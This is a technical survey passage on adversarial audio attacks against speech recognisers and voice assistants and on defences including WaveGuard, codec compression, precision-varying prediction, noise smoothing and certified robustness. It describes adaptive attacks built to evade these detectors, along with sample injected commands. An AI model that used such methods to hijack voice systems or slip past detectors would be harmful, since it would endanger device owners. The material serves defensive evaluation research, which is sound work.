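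The prefix check did better than the filters here. With a cut at three quarters of the recording, it detected AudioShield with an AUC of 0.88, although the AUC fell to 0.74 for a weaker setting of AudioShield. An eavesdropper who knows the system could try to undo the perturbation with the same encoder and decoder, but when Jin and colleagues tried this, the speech became unintelligible and the WER rose to 105%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* likewise found that changing speech features gets past defences that work against ordinary waveform attacks on Whisper.

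## Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation: WaveGuard

The filters of the previous section often failed to bring back the spoken words, but they usually destroyed the attacker's sentence, while ordinary recordings came through almost unchanged. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues used this difference to build the detector they describe in *WaveGuard*. It transcribes a recording $x$, applies a transformation $g$, transcribes the result and compares the two texts. It flags the recording as attacked if

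$$d\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big) > t,$$

where $f$ is the recogniser and $t$ a threshold. The distance $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

In one WaveGuard example, a speaker says "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". DeepSpeech transcribed the recording correctly before and after each of five transformations, so the distance was 0. Carlini and Wagner's attack then made DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com". After one transformation, DeepSpeech transcribed the attacked recording as "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about". The two transcripts have 22 and 46 characters, so they are at least 24 edits apart and the distance is at least 0.52. This is above the threshold of 0.33 for that transformation, so the detector raises an alarm. Another transformation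 gave "srown to withe cot gom", which matches neither sentence. It is about ten edits from the attacker's text, a distance of 0.45, which is also enough for an alarm.

### Five transformations, four attacks

Three of the transformations are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, down-sampling to 6 kHz and back, and a filter that turns down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion reduces the spectrogram to 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the ear hears pitch, and throws away the phase (where each wave is in its cycle). It then has to estimate the phase to get back to a waveform. Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats each sample as a weighted sum of the previous $p$ samples plus a remainder:

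$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n).$$

The weights $a_k$ describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract during a 25-millisecond window. The transformation keeps 20 weights per window and replaces the remainder $e(n)$ with random noise.

Hussain and colleagues tested all five on 100 Common Voice recordings. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, two attacks by Qin and colleagues (the masked one and the one that survives echoes), and a universal untargeted attack, which adds the same perturbation to every recording. The table gives the detector's AUC.

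| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, masked | Qin, echo-proof | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Down-sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Filter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The universal attack is harder to detect because it only garbles the original sentence, so the two transcripts have more in common. A targeted attack can also be hard to detect if the transformation is too gentle. After rounding, one echo-proof example changed from "hey google cancel my medical appointment" to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That is about six edits in 43 characters, a distance of 0.14. The detector would have let this command through because the distance was below the threshold of 0.26.

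*Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) describes another kind of untargeted attack that needs no access to the recogniser. It finds the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask, and either deletes them or raises them to the edge of audibility. WaveGuard detected these recordings less well than Carlini and Wagner's, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

### What an alarm costs

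Almost all the speech a voice assistant receives is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can make a detector useless. Suppose an assistant receives a million commands a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches every attack but also flags 1% of ordinary commands would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. *WaveGuard* reports very high detection of targeted attacks with no false alarms. But the test included only 100 ordinary recordings, so this result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%.

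An alarm also doesn't reveal what the speaker said, though the second transcript sometimes does. For one masked example, four of the five transformations recovered "this is no place for you" exactly. For the echo-proof example above, the speaker had said "he did find it soon after dawn and not far from the sand pits", but mel inversion gave "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment". The system can refuse to cancel the appointment, but it can't recover the original sentence from that transcript. An attacker who only wants to stop a device from obeying its owner may therefore have no reason to avoid triggering the alarm.

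The second transcription doubles the recogniser's work, but if both transcriptions run in parallel, the transformation is the only added delay. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took an average of 2.5 seconds per recording, mel inversion 0.57 seconds and LPC 0.78 seconds, so these two transformations lengthen the wait by 22% and 31% respectively. Rounding takes a thousandth of a second.

### An attacker who knows the transformation

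To get past the detector, both transcripts must match the attacker's text $\tau$. Hussain and colleagues therefore attacked their own system with

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\, \tau) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\, \tau) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the CTC loss. They gave the two transcripts equal weight, ran 5,000 steps and lowered the limit $\epsilon$ by a fifth whenever both transcripts were exactly right. The straight-through gradient was good enough for rounding and the filter. For the other three they wrote differentiable versions and used these on the backward pass. They even gave the attacker the random seed for the noise in LPC.

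The next table shows how large the perturbation was on the 16-bit scale, how loud its peak was relative to the speech, and how well the detector still worked.

| Transformation | Perturbation size | Peak level | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filter | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Down-sampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
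| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |

The three simple transformations failed against perturbations quieter than the background noise in a quiet room. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the transcripts of attacked recordings changed less after the transformation than those of ordinary speech did. Mel inversion and LPC failed completely only when the perturbation was more than 25 times as large as the one that fools an undefended recogniser.

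However, LPC was missing many attacks well before that. Its reported accuracy at a size of 1,000 was 72.5%. It had raised no false alarms on the same ordinary recordings at the same threshold, so it must have missed 55 of the 100 attacks. Since 72 of the 100 produced the exact target text, at least 27 must have both produced that text and evaded detection. Those perturbations peak at about 7% of the speech's peak. They are audible, but a listener would still understand the speech.

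### Why rebuilding the audio worked better

Hussain and colleagues argue that mel inversion and LPC mainly keep the information that people use to understand speech. To survive them, a perturbation must therefore change the speech sounds themselves, which is hard to do quietly. They add that an attack on an image classifier has to preserve only one label, while an attack on a recogniser has to get every letter right both before and after the transformation.

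The idea that the transformation removes whatever the ear ignores is plausible for LPC, which keeps only 20 weights from each window. It is less convincing for mel inversion, because DeepSpeech computes its own features from mel bands, so a perturbation that fools it must be present in those bands. WaveGuard argues that estimating the magnitudes and the phase distorts the signal, and that this distortion disrupts the perturbation. Mel inversion also detected attacks over a wide range of band counts, which fits this explanation better than the first. However, an attacker can plan for distortion but cannot recover information that the transformation has removed.

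There are also signs that the attack was weak. With the straight-through gradient, the attack on LPC failed even at a limit of 16,000, where the perturbation peaks higher than the speech, and the detector caught every example. Failure at that size suggests that the attack was faulty. With a better gradient, the attack on LPC succeeded at 2,167, and a still better gradient might succeed at a lower level. The attack also lowered its limit only when both transcripts matched the target perfectly, which was stricter than necessary because the detector lets them differ by about a third of their characters.

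The sizes in the table are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs. Rebuilding the audio probably forces attackers to add more distortion, but the experiments can't show how much more. The prefix check of Yang and colleagues also seemed to resist their adaptive attacks, until an attack with a better loss function defeated it with about 1 dB more distortion.

Nobody seems to have published a stronger adaptive attack on the mel or LPC detector, and later tests mostly reuse existing attacks. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that the protection varied with the choice of transformation. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used WaveGuard to clean audio for Whisper instead of detecting attacks, and the word error rate was 57% under the paper's own attack.

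### MP3, AAC and a test on speaker recognition

Lossy compression seems a natural transformation to try, because a masked perturbation consists of the sounds that MP3 and AAC discard. *ADAGIO* (2018) was an early tool that let users attack a recording and then try compressing it with MP3 or the speech codec AMR as a defence.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on a different task, speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking rather than what they say. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, they tried 22 transformations against seven attacks. Their main system told ten speakers apart with 99.8% accuracy on clean recordings. The attacks were untargeted, and most could change each audio sample by no more than 0.2% of full scale, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale.

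Most of the transformations failed once the attacker adapted to them. The exceptions were five constant-bit-rate codecs (MP3, AAC, AMR, Speex and Opus). These are not differentiable, so Chen and colleagues used the straight-through gradient, but their adaptive PGD attack reduced accuracy no further than the ordinary one. They concluded that the technique, which works well against image defences, cannot defeat these codecs.

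That finding is about the technique and doesn't show that the codecs are robust. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so a defence can never be safer against adaptive attackers than against ordinary ones. After ten steps of the ordinary attack, PGD, the system identified the right speaker in only 17.4% of recordings with Opus, 7.2% with Speex, 6.4% with AMR, 2.8% with AAC and none with MP3.

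Chen and colleagues also explain why the gradient was bad. The straight-through method assumes that the compressed recording lines up with the original sample by sample, but with these codecs it does not. At 16,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 1 kHz tone lasts 16 samples, so a shift of only eight samples reverses the sign of the gradient at that frequency. They suggest aligning the two signals first or finding a better approximation, but leave both for later work.

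Two more results suggest that the white-box attack was weak. FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs, lowered accuracy by 53 percentage points with AAC and 17 with MP3 once it took the codec into account. A black-box attack that makes progress where a white-box attack makes none is close to one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The white-box attack also succeeded when it had no fixed size limit, although the SNR fell by about 20 dB for AAC and 18 dB for MP3. The MP3 figure is not far from the roughly 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner needed to get past MP3.

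MP3 and AAC at a variable bit rate were much easier to break. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by 60 to 70 points while the SNR fell by no more than 4.1 dB. The strength of the compression may matter more than whether the rate varies, since the variable-rate versions changed the signal much less. They lowered accuracy on clean speech by at most 0.2 points, compared with 3.4 for constant-rate MP3 and 7.1 for constant-rate AAC.

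The best defence in the study combined adversarial training with feature compression, a new method that groups similar moments of a recording and replaces each group with its average. Against PGD with 100 steps, the combination kept 85.5% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues then tuned the attack, using smaller steps and averaging over 275 random groupings instead of 50. On a sample of 1,000 recordings, the figures fell to 60.6% and 47.0%, shrinking the combination's advantage by more than half. Feature compression is also unlikely to suit speech recognition, because it keeps only a fifth of the moments and can change their order, which may do little harm when identifying a voice but would scramble the words.

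### Changing the model's precision

A detector can also slightly change the recogniser instead of the audio. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, run the same model in three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16, and measure how much the transcripts differ. Ordinary speech gives nearly the same text each time, while a finely tuned perturbation often works in only one format. On English recordings, the detector's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for CTC and recurrent encoder-decoder models, but only 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper.

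Their adaptive attack averages the loss over all three formats. On German recordings it produced the target text every time, and the AUC fell to 0.47 or 0.48. The perturbation had to be only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder than in the ordinary attack. The small increase was expected, since a transformation that barely affects the recogniser adds little for the attacker to overcome.

Pizarro and colleagues then added a second signal, the recogniser's uncertainty about each symbol, measured in all three formats. The adaptive attack still got past the detector, with an AUC of about 0.5. But the perturbation became nearly as strong as the speech, with an SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, and anyone listening would notice it. However, the adaptive attacks ran for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, even though the adaptive problem is harder. With more steps, the attacker might well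 find a quieter perturbation.

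## Adding random noise and voting on the transcripts

In randomised smoothing, a defender adds random noise to the recording and can repeat the process with fresh noise. Changing a model's number format also disturbs it slightly, but with added noise the defender can choose the size of the disturbance. The method works well for image classifiers, which can take a majority vote over their predictions for many noisy copies of an image. It is harder to use for speech recognition, because the noise itself causes errors and the noisy transcripts hardly ever agree.

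### Why noise can drown a perturbation

The defence adds independent Gaussian noise to every audio sample. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, usually measured on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1. If the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) level of 0.1, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives an SNR of 20 dB, which is audible as a hiss. A perturbation at an SNR of 35 dB has a typical level of about 0.0018, so the noise is more than five times as strong.

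However, noise can be stronger than the attack and still fail to stop it. A toy recogniser might multiply each of 48,000 samples by either +1 or −1 and add up the results. An attacker who knows the signs can push every sample by 0.0018 in the direction that raises the total, which raises it by $0.0018 \times 48{,}000 \approx 86$. Random pushes mostly cancel, so the noise changes the total by only about $0.01 \times \sqrt{48{,}000} \approx 2$, which is far too little to offset the attack.

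Noise helps against attacks on real recognisers because these systems are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one sample depends on the values of the others. A perturbation tuned for thousands of steps to produce one exact sentence relies heavily on those values, and noise changes all of them. This is probably why Carlini and Wagner's first examples stopped producing their target text when weak noise was added. Noise should help less against an untargeted perturbation, which needs less precision because almost any wrong transcript will do.

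A detector called Noise Flooding uses this fragility by measuring how much random noise it takes to change the transcript. When Pizarro and colleagues tested it on ordinary targeted attacks, its AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 for CTC models, Transformers and Whisper, but only 0.70 to 0.73 for recurrent encoder-decoders. It took more than seven seconds per recording because it has to run the recogniser many times.

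### Why a majority vote fails

For a classifier $f$, the smoothed prediction is the most common answer under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose an image classifier labels 83 noisy copies of a photograph "cat", 12 "dog" and 5 "fox". An attacker would have to turn at least 36 of the "cat" votes into "dog" votes to change the result. Votes like these also make it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

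A recogniser has far more possible answers. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy passes over one recording typically give 100 different transcripts. For example, if noise leaves each word with an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-word sentence comes out entirely right with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. About one of the 100 transcripts would then be correct, and it would have a single vote, like nearly all the others.

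Voting letter by letter does not solve the problem either. If one transcript has an extra letter near the beginning, every later letter shifts by one place, so the vote compares letters that don't correspond.

### Noise without a vote

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested noise without voting. They attacked DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer, an encoder-decoder of the same general type as Whisper, on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. To defend them, they added noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ before transcription, trained the recogniser on noisy recordings, or did both. Noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ had little effect, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ raised the WER of both recognisers to 70% or more.

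The targeted attack was the masked one of Qin and colleagues. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Recogniser and defence | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise before transcription | 20.9 | 98.8 | 80.1 |
| DeepSpeech 2, training on noise | 13.2 | 97.2 | 82.6 |
| DeepSpeech 2, both | 14.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
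| Transformer, no defence | 4.4 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Transformer, noise before transcription | 11.9 | 103.0 | 24.7 |
| Transformer, training on noise | 5.6 | 99.7 | 12.6 |
| Transformer, both | 5.6 | 98.7 | 26.4 |

On DeepSpeech 2, noise removed most of the attacker's sentence from the transcript but did not restore the speaker's sentence. A voice assistant with this defence would probably ignore the false command, but it would not transcribe its owner's words correctly. Żelasko and colleagues also tested a vocoder, which rebuilds the waveform, and it recovered more of the spoken words. On the Transformer, noise left most of the attacker's words in the transcript.

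The difference between the two recognisers may have more to do with the attacks than with the models. The attack on DeepSpeech 2 began with a limit of 0.01 on the change to any sample, while the attack on the Transformer began with 0.75. Noise at 0.01 is unlikely to mask a perturbation that loud. Żelasko and colleagues mention the high magnitude of the Transformer perturbations as a possible reason why these also damaged DeepSpeech 2's transcripts.

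The attack on DeepSpeech 2 was also short, with at most 100 steps to find the target text and 25 to hide the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner had allowed 5,000 steps. Olivier and Raj later attacked a DeepSpeech 2 model that had also been trained on noise, and their attack reached a target WER of 0% once they allowed a loud enough perturbation. The target WERs of 80 to 87% therefore reflect the limits on the attack as much as the defence.

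Żelasko and colleagues also ran PGD, with only seven steps. When no sample could change by more than 0.001, PGD raised DeepSpeech 2's WER to 46% without a defence and to 30–32% with the three noise defences. At a limit of 0.01, the defences helped much less, lowering WER from 98% to 86–91%. At 0.0001, they made the results worse, raising WER from 15% to 21–25%.

The PGD results for the Transformer are hard to trust. At a limit of 0.01, seven steps of PGD raised the undefended model's WER to only 23%, while a single-step attack raised it to 65%. Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack outperforming a multi-step one as a warning sign. The cause seems to be label smoothing, a training technique that keeps a model from becoming fully confident in its answers. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained the Transformer without it, PGD raised the WER to 59% and the single-step attack to only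 22%.

### Getting the recogniser used to noise

Olivier and Raj wanted to recover the spoken words as well as block the attacker's text. They also used DeepSpeech 2 and LibriSpeech. The added noise alone raised the clean WER from 8% to 34% with $\sigma = 0.01$, and to 72% with $\sigma = 0.02$.

Fine-tuning the recogniser on recordings with the same amount of noise adapted it to the hiss and brought the clean WER back down to 11% at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 19% at $\sigma = 0.02$.

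Speech enhancement is an alternative that leaves the recogniser unchanged. Olivier and Raj added noise and then filtered the recording to take some of it out again. Filters of this type estimate the ratio $\xi$ of speech power to noise power at each moment and frequency. A common version multiplies that part of the sound by

$$G = \frac{\xi}{1+\xi}.$$

The filter keeps 90% of the amplitude where the speech is nine times as powerful as the noise, and 20% where the speech has a quarter of the noise's power. Enhancement lowered the clean WER from 34% to 23% at $\sigma = 0.01$.

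Adding noise and then filtering it out can disrupt an attack, because the filter cannot recover the original waveform exactly. It also turns down the quiet parts of the spectrum, where a faint perturbation may have much of its effect.

### Voting word by word

Olivier and Raj combined the noisy transcripts using ROVER, a method Fiscus designed to merge the outputs of different recognisers (*A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, 1997). ROVER first lines up the transcripts so that matching words share a column, with a blank wherever a transcript has no word. It then takes the most common entry in each column.

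Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen light off" and three noisy passes give these transcripts:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | please | turn | the | chicken | light | off |
| Pass 2 | please | turn | – | kitchen | light | of |
| Pass 3 | peas | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |
| Vote | please | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |

The three transcripts differ and each contains mistakes, but the voted transcript is entirely correct. The alignment matters because Pass 2 is missing a word. Without the blank, its "kitchen" would be counted against "the", and every later word would be one column too early.

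Aligning all the transcripts at once would be difficult to implement, so ROVER adds them one at a time, and the order can affect the result. It also votes on each column separately, ignoring context. In Fiscus's original version, the vote among three recognisers tied on 5,320 of roughly 30,000 words, and the program broke these ties arbitrarily. Even so, voting over five recognisers gave a WER of 39.7%, compared with 44.9% for the best of the five alone.

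Fiscus's gain came from combining recognisers that made different mistakes. Olivier and Raj instead ran one recogniser on 16 noisy copies of the same recording, and the different noise in each copy produced somewhat different mistakes. Voting cut the clean WER of the noise-trained model from 11% to 9% at $\sigma = 0.01$ and from 19% to 14% at $\sigma = 0.02$. Weighting each vote by the recogniser's confidence did not help.

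But a perturbation pushes all 16 copies in the same direction. If it makes two of the three passes above output "chicken", the vote outputs "chicken" too. Voting should therefore do little against an attack, and Olivier and Raj's results are consistent with this.

### How well the trained defence held up

The table shows ground-truth WER (%) under untargeted PGD at four SNRs, and the SNR at which Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack succeeded. Every row has $\sigma = 0.01$ except the first, which has no noise, and the last. In every attack on a system that adds noise before transcription, Olivier and Raj averaged the gradient over 16 noise draws.

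| Defence | Clean | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 27 dB |
| Training on noise only | 12 | 50 | 64 | 82 | 100 | 19 dB |
| Noise only | 34 | 58 | 66 | 84 | 95 | 15 dB |
| Noise and training | 11 | 30 | 46 | 57 | 82 | 14 dB |
| Noise, training and voting | 9 | 31 | 43 | 59 | 81 | 14 dB |
| Noise, enhancement and voting | 20 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 10 dB |
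| Noise of 0.02, training and voting | 14 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 | 8 dB |

Voting made almost no difference under attack. At 25 dB the WER was 57% without it and 59% with it, a gap that could easily be chance on 100 recordings. Most of the protection came from combining noise with training, since neither did nearly as well alone. Voting over sixteen passes takes sixteen times the computing, and its only benefit is to lower clean WER by about two points at $\sigma = 0.01$ and five at $\sigma = 0.02$.

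The trained defence did very well against the targeted attack. The attacker still got the chosen text nearly right, with a target WER of 6 to 8%, but needed a much louder perturbation to do it. A perturbation has about 4% of the speech's amplitude at 27 dB, 20% at 14 dB, and 40% at 8 dB, a level any listener would notice.

The defence hindered untargeted attacks much less than targeted ones. At 35 dB, PGD raised the WER of the trained defence with voting from 9% to 31%, compared with 63% for the undefended system. Allowing for the errors each system makes without an attack, the defence removed about 60% of the errors the attack added. At 25 dB, it removed a little under half and left a WER of 59%. Doubling the random noise forced the targeted attack to be 6 dB louder, but the WER under PGD stayed about the same and the clean WER rose by five points.

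Olivier and Raj concluded that their strongest defence was robust to all attacks with inaudible noise, but only the results for targeted attacks support this. Their paper *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, published a year later, described 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible. At 30 dB, the defended recogniser got 43% of the words wrong under untargeted attack. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), from the same year, called a WER of 45% "unsatisfying" for video captions. It would be fair to conclude that none of the inaudible attacks they tried could make the recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice.

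How well MP3 compression, tested for comparison, worked as a defence depended heavily on the type of attack. The targeted attack needed 16 dB to defeat it, nearly as loud as it needed to be against the trained defence. But under PGD at 35 dB, the WER with MP3 was 59%, hardly better than with no defence.

### How much the averaging mattered

Olivier and Raj also ran PGD without the averaging, to measure how much of the defence's apparent strength came from a noisy gradient.

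| PGD attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29 | 39 | 54 | 66 | 90 |
| Adaptive | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 92 |

The adaptive attack was better at every level, by two to seven points of WER. Olivier and Raj label the system as their trained defence, but the adaptive figures are identical to those for the version with enhancement and voting, so the comparison probably used that version.

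They argue that their results, which all come from the adaptive attack, show real robustness and not just a poor gradient estimate. The small gap makes this plausible but does not prove it. Averaging 16 draws cuts the random error in the gradient only to a quarter, and PGD ran for 50 steps. In the speaker recognition tests of Chen and colleagues, a better-tuned attack with far more averaging reduced the measured robustness considerably.

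*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends first attacking a version of the defence that uses the same noise every time. If that fails, the attack is probably faulty. If it works, the tester can bring the randomness back step by step and see whether the success rate falls.

The unpredictability of the noise may not matter much. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converted several randomised defences into deterministic ones and found that they were just as robust. For speech, this would mean adding the same 16 noise patterns to every recording. In Olivier and Raj's tests, adding noise before transcription did help, lowering the noise-trained model's WER from 50% to 30% at 35 dB. The 2023 finding implies that this benefit comes from what the noise does to the signal, and would remain even if the attacker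 knew the noise in advance.

Adding new noise on each attempt can even help an attacker who is allowed to retry. If a recording succeeds against one noise draw in ten, playing it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success, whereas a fixed defence would produce the same transcript all 20 times.

### Whisper and a talking assistant

Whisper should suit this defence because it already handles noise well and may not need extra training. Olivier and Raj tested this on the multilingual base model, the second smallest in the family, using 75 LibriSpeech recordings and 200 steps of PGD.

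| Noise | Clean WER | WER at 40 dB | WER at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| $\sigma = 0.03$ | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Noise of 0.02 removed most of the damage but nearly tripled errors in normal use. The higher noise level was worse on every measure, presumably because the noise itself caused the extra errors. Olivier and Raj don't mention averaging the gradient in this experiment, so an adaptive attack might do better.

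*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for models that clean up noisy speech. Adding Gaussian noise protected the models reasonably well, but only when it was strong enough to make them worse at cleaning up speech. The attacker in that study did not know about the added noise either.

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested added noise against inaudible attacks, though not on a speech recogniser. The target was an assistant that listens and talks at the same time, without writing a transcript first. The attacker knew the defence and kept the perturbation below the masking threshold, where the speech should hide it. Without a defence, the assistant gave the attacker's chosen response in 91.7% of attempts. Adding noise to the input, following Olivier and Raj's method, cut this to 28.9%.

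More than a quarter of inaudible targeted attacks still succeeded. The input noise also raised the WER in normal use from 7.4% to 9.8% and made the assistant worse at taking turns in conversation. Shamsaie and Modarressi's own method adds noise only during training, some of it shaped to match the masking threshold. It cut the attack success rate to 8.3%, with a WER of 7.7%. They used input noise only as a baseline, so a team trying to make it work might have tuned it better.

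### Changing the precision instead of adding noise

Precision-varying prediction, which Pizarro and colleagues also used as a detector, can protect a recogniser without adding noise to the recording. Each time the system transcribes, it picks a number format at random from 32-bit FP32 and the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. The formats round numbers differently. FP32 stores 1.01 almost exactly, while FP16 stores it as about 1.0098 and BF16 as about 1.0078. These small errors pass through every layer of the network and may stop a finely tuned perturbation from working.

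The method needs only one pass and no retraining, and it barely affects accuracy on ordinary speech. Whisper's clean WER stayed at about 2.0% whichever format it used. The one clear exception was a recurrent encoder-decoder trained in FP16, whose WER rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Pizarro and colleagues tested the defence by running Carlini and Wagner's attack for 4,000 steps on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. In one example from their demonstration page, *Precision Varying Prediction*, the attack turned "Robin Fitzooth" into "and one more this morning". The next table shows target WER for models trained and attacked in FP32, and how often a randomly chosen format still produced the attacker's exact sentence.

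| Recogniser | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | Random format | Exact target, random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0% | 6.4% | 25.7% | 10.9% | 61% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0% | 22.0% | 34.2% | 18.5% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0% | 24.9% | 44.4% | 23.9% | 69% |
| Whisper | 0% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 47.3% | 56% |

This is weak protection even against an attacker who knows nothing about it. These four models still transcribed the attacker's complete sentence more than half the time. One reason is that a third of the random choices select the format the attack was made for. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can play the recording again, and after five attempts the chance of getting the right format at least once is 87%. The masked attack did even better against the Transformers, producing the exact target 85 to 88% of the time.

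Pizarro and colleagues compared the transcripts of the attacked audio only with the attacker's text, so these figures don't show whether any of the spoken words were recovered. The CTC model seems unlikely to have recovered many, since about three quarters of the attacker's words remained even in BF16.

The adaptive attack that got past the detector also defeats random selection, because a perturbation that works in all three formats works whichever one the system picks. Pizarro and colleagues tried the attack only on CTC models. Whisper was the most sensitive to a change of format, so attacking it might require a larger increase.

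An adaptive attack had already targeted EMPIR, a similar defence for images that takes a majority vote among models with different precisions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that ordinary gradient descent through the whole group was expected to be enough to defeat it. Random noise forces an attacker to estimate an average over endless possible draws, whereas precision-varying prediction has only three cases, and the attacker can compute the gradient for each.

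## What can be proved about a noise defence

The results so far come from testing particular attacks, and a better attack could always overturn them. Smoothed classifiers come with a proof that holds whatever method the attacker uses, and Olivier and Raj extended it to speech recognition. The extended proof is valid, but for a recording of ordinary length it covers only perturbations much fainter than those attackers use.

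### The guarantee for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large a perturbation a classifier smoothed with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ can withstand. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an input $x$ get the label "cat", and $p$ is more than half. Then "cat" remains the most common label for every perturbation $\delta$ with

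$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)$ is about 3.09.

To prove this, we can think of the noisy copies of $x$ as a cloud that the perturbation moves by $\delta$ without changing its shape. A share $p$ of the original cloud gets the label "cat", and we want the smallest share of the moved cloud that could get the same label. The worst classifier would give other labels to the points that the move makes relatively more common. How much more common a point becomes depends only on its position along $\delta$, so the worst boundary is a plane perpendicular to $\delta$.

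Only the noise along one line now matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie on the "cat" side, the plane must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. The perturbation moves the cloud's centre towards the plane by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves a "cat" share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

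This is more than half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to neural networks of any size. The radius $R$ can't be made larger without knowing more about the classifier, because a classifier with this flat boundary would change its answer just beyond $R$.

In practice, one has to estimate $p$ by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If 83 of 100 copies get the label "cat", the true share could be as low as about 0.69 at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then about $0.5\sigma$, rather than the $0.95\sigma$ that a true share of 0.83 would give. Rounding can also cause errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a simple classifier for which ordinary computer arithmetic produces false certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure.

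### From labels to transcripts

Noisy transcripts rarely agree, so Olivier and Raj sort them into two classes. A transcript is good if its WER against a chosen reference sentence $s$ is below a chosen threshold $k$. If the reference is "please turn the kitchen light off" and the threshold is 40%, any transcript with at most two word errors is good.

The recogniser and this check together form a classifier with two labels, so the proof applies unchanged. If noisy copies of $x$ give good transcripts with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then

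$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta+\eta),\, s) < k\big] > \tfrac12 \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\eta$ is the random noise.

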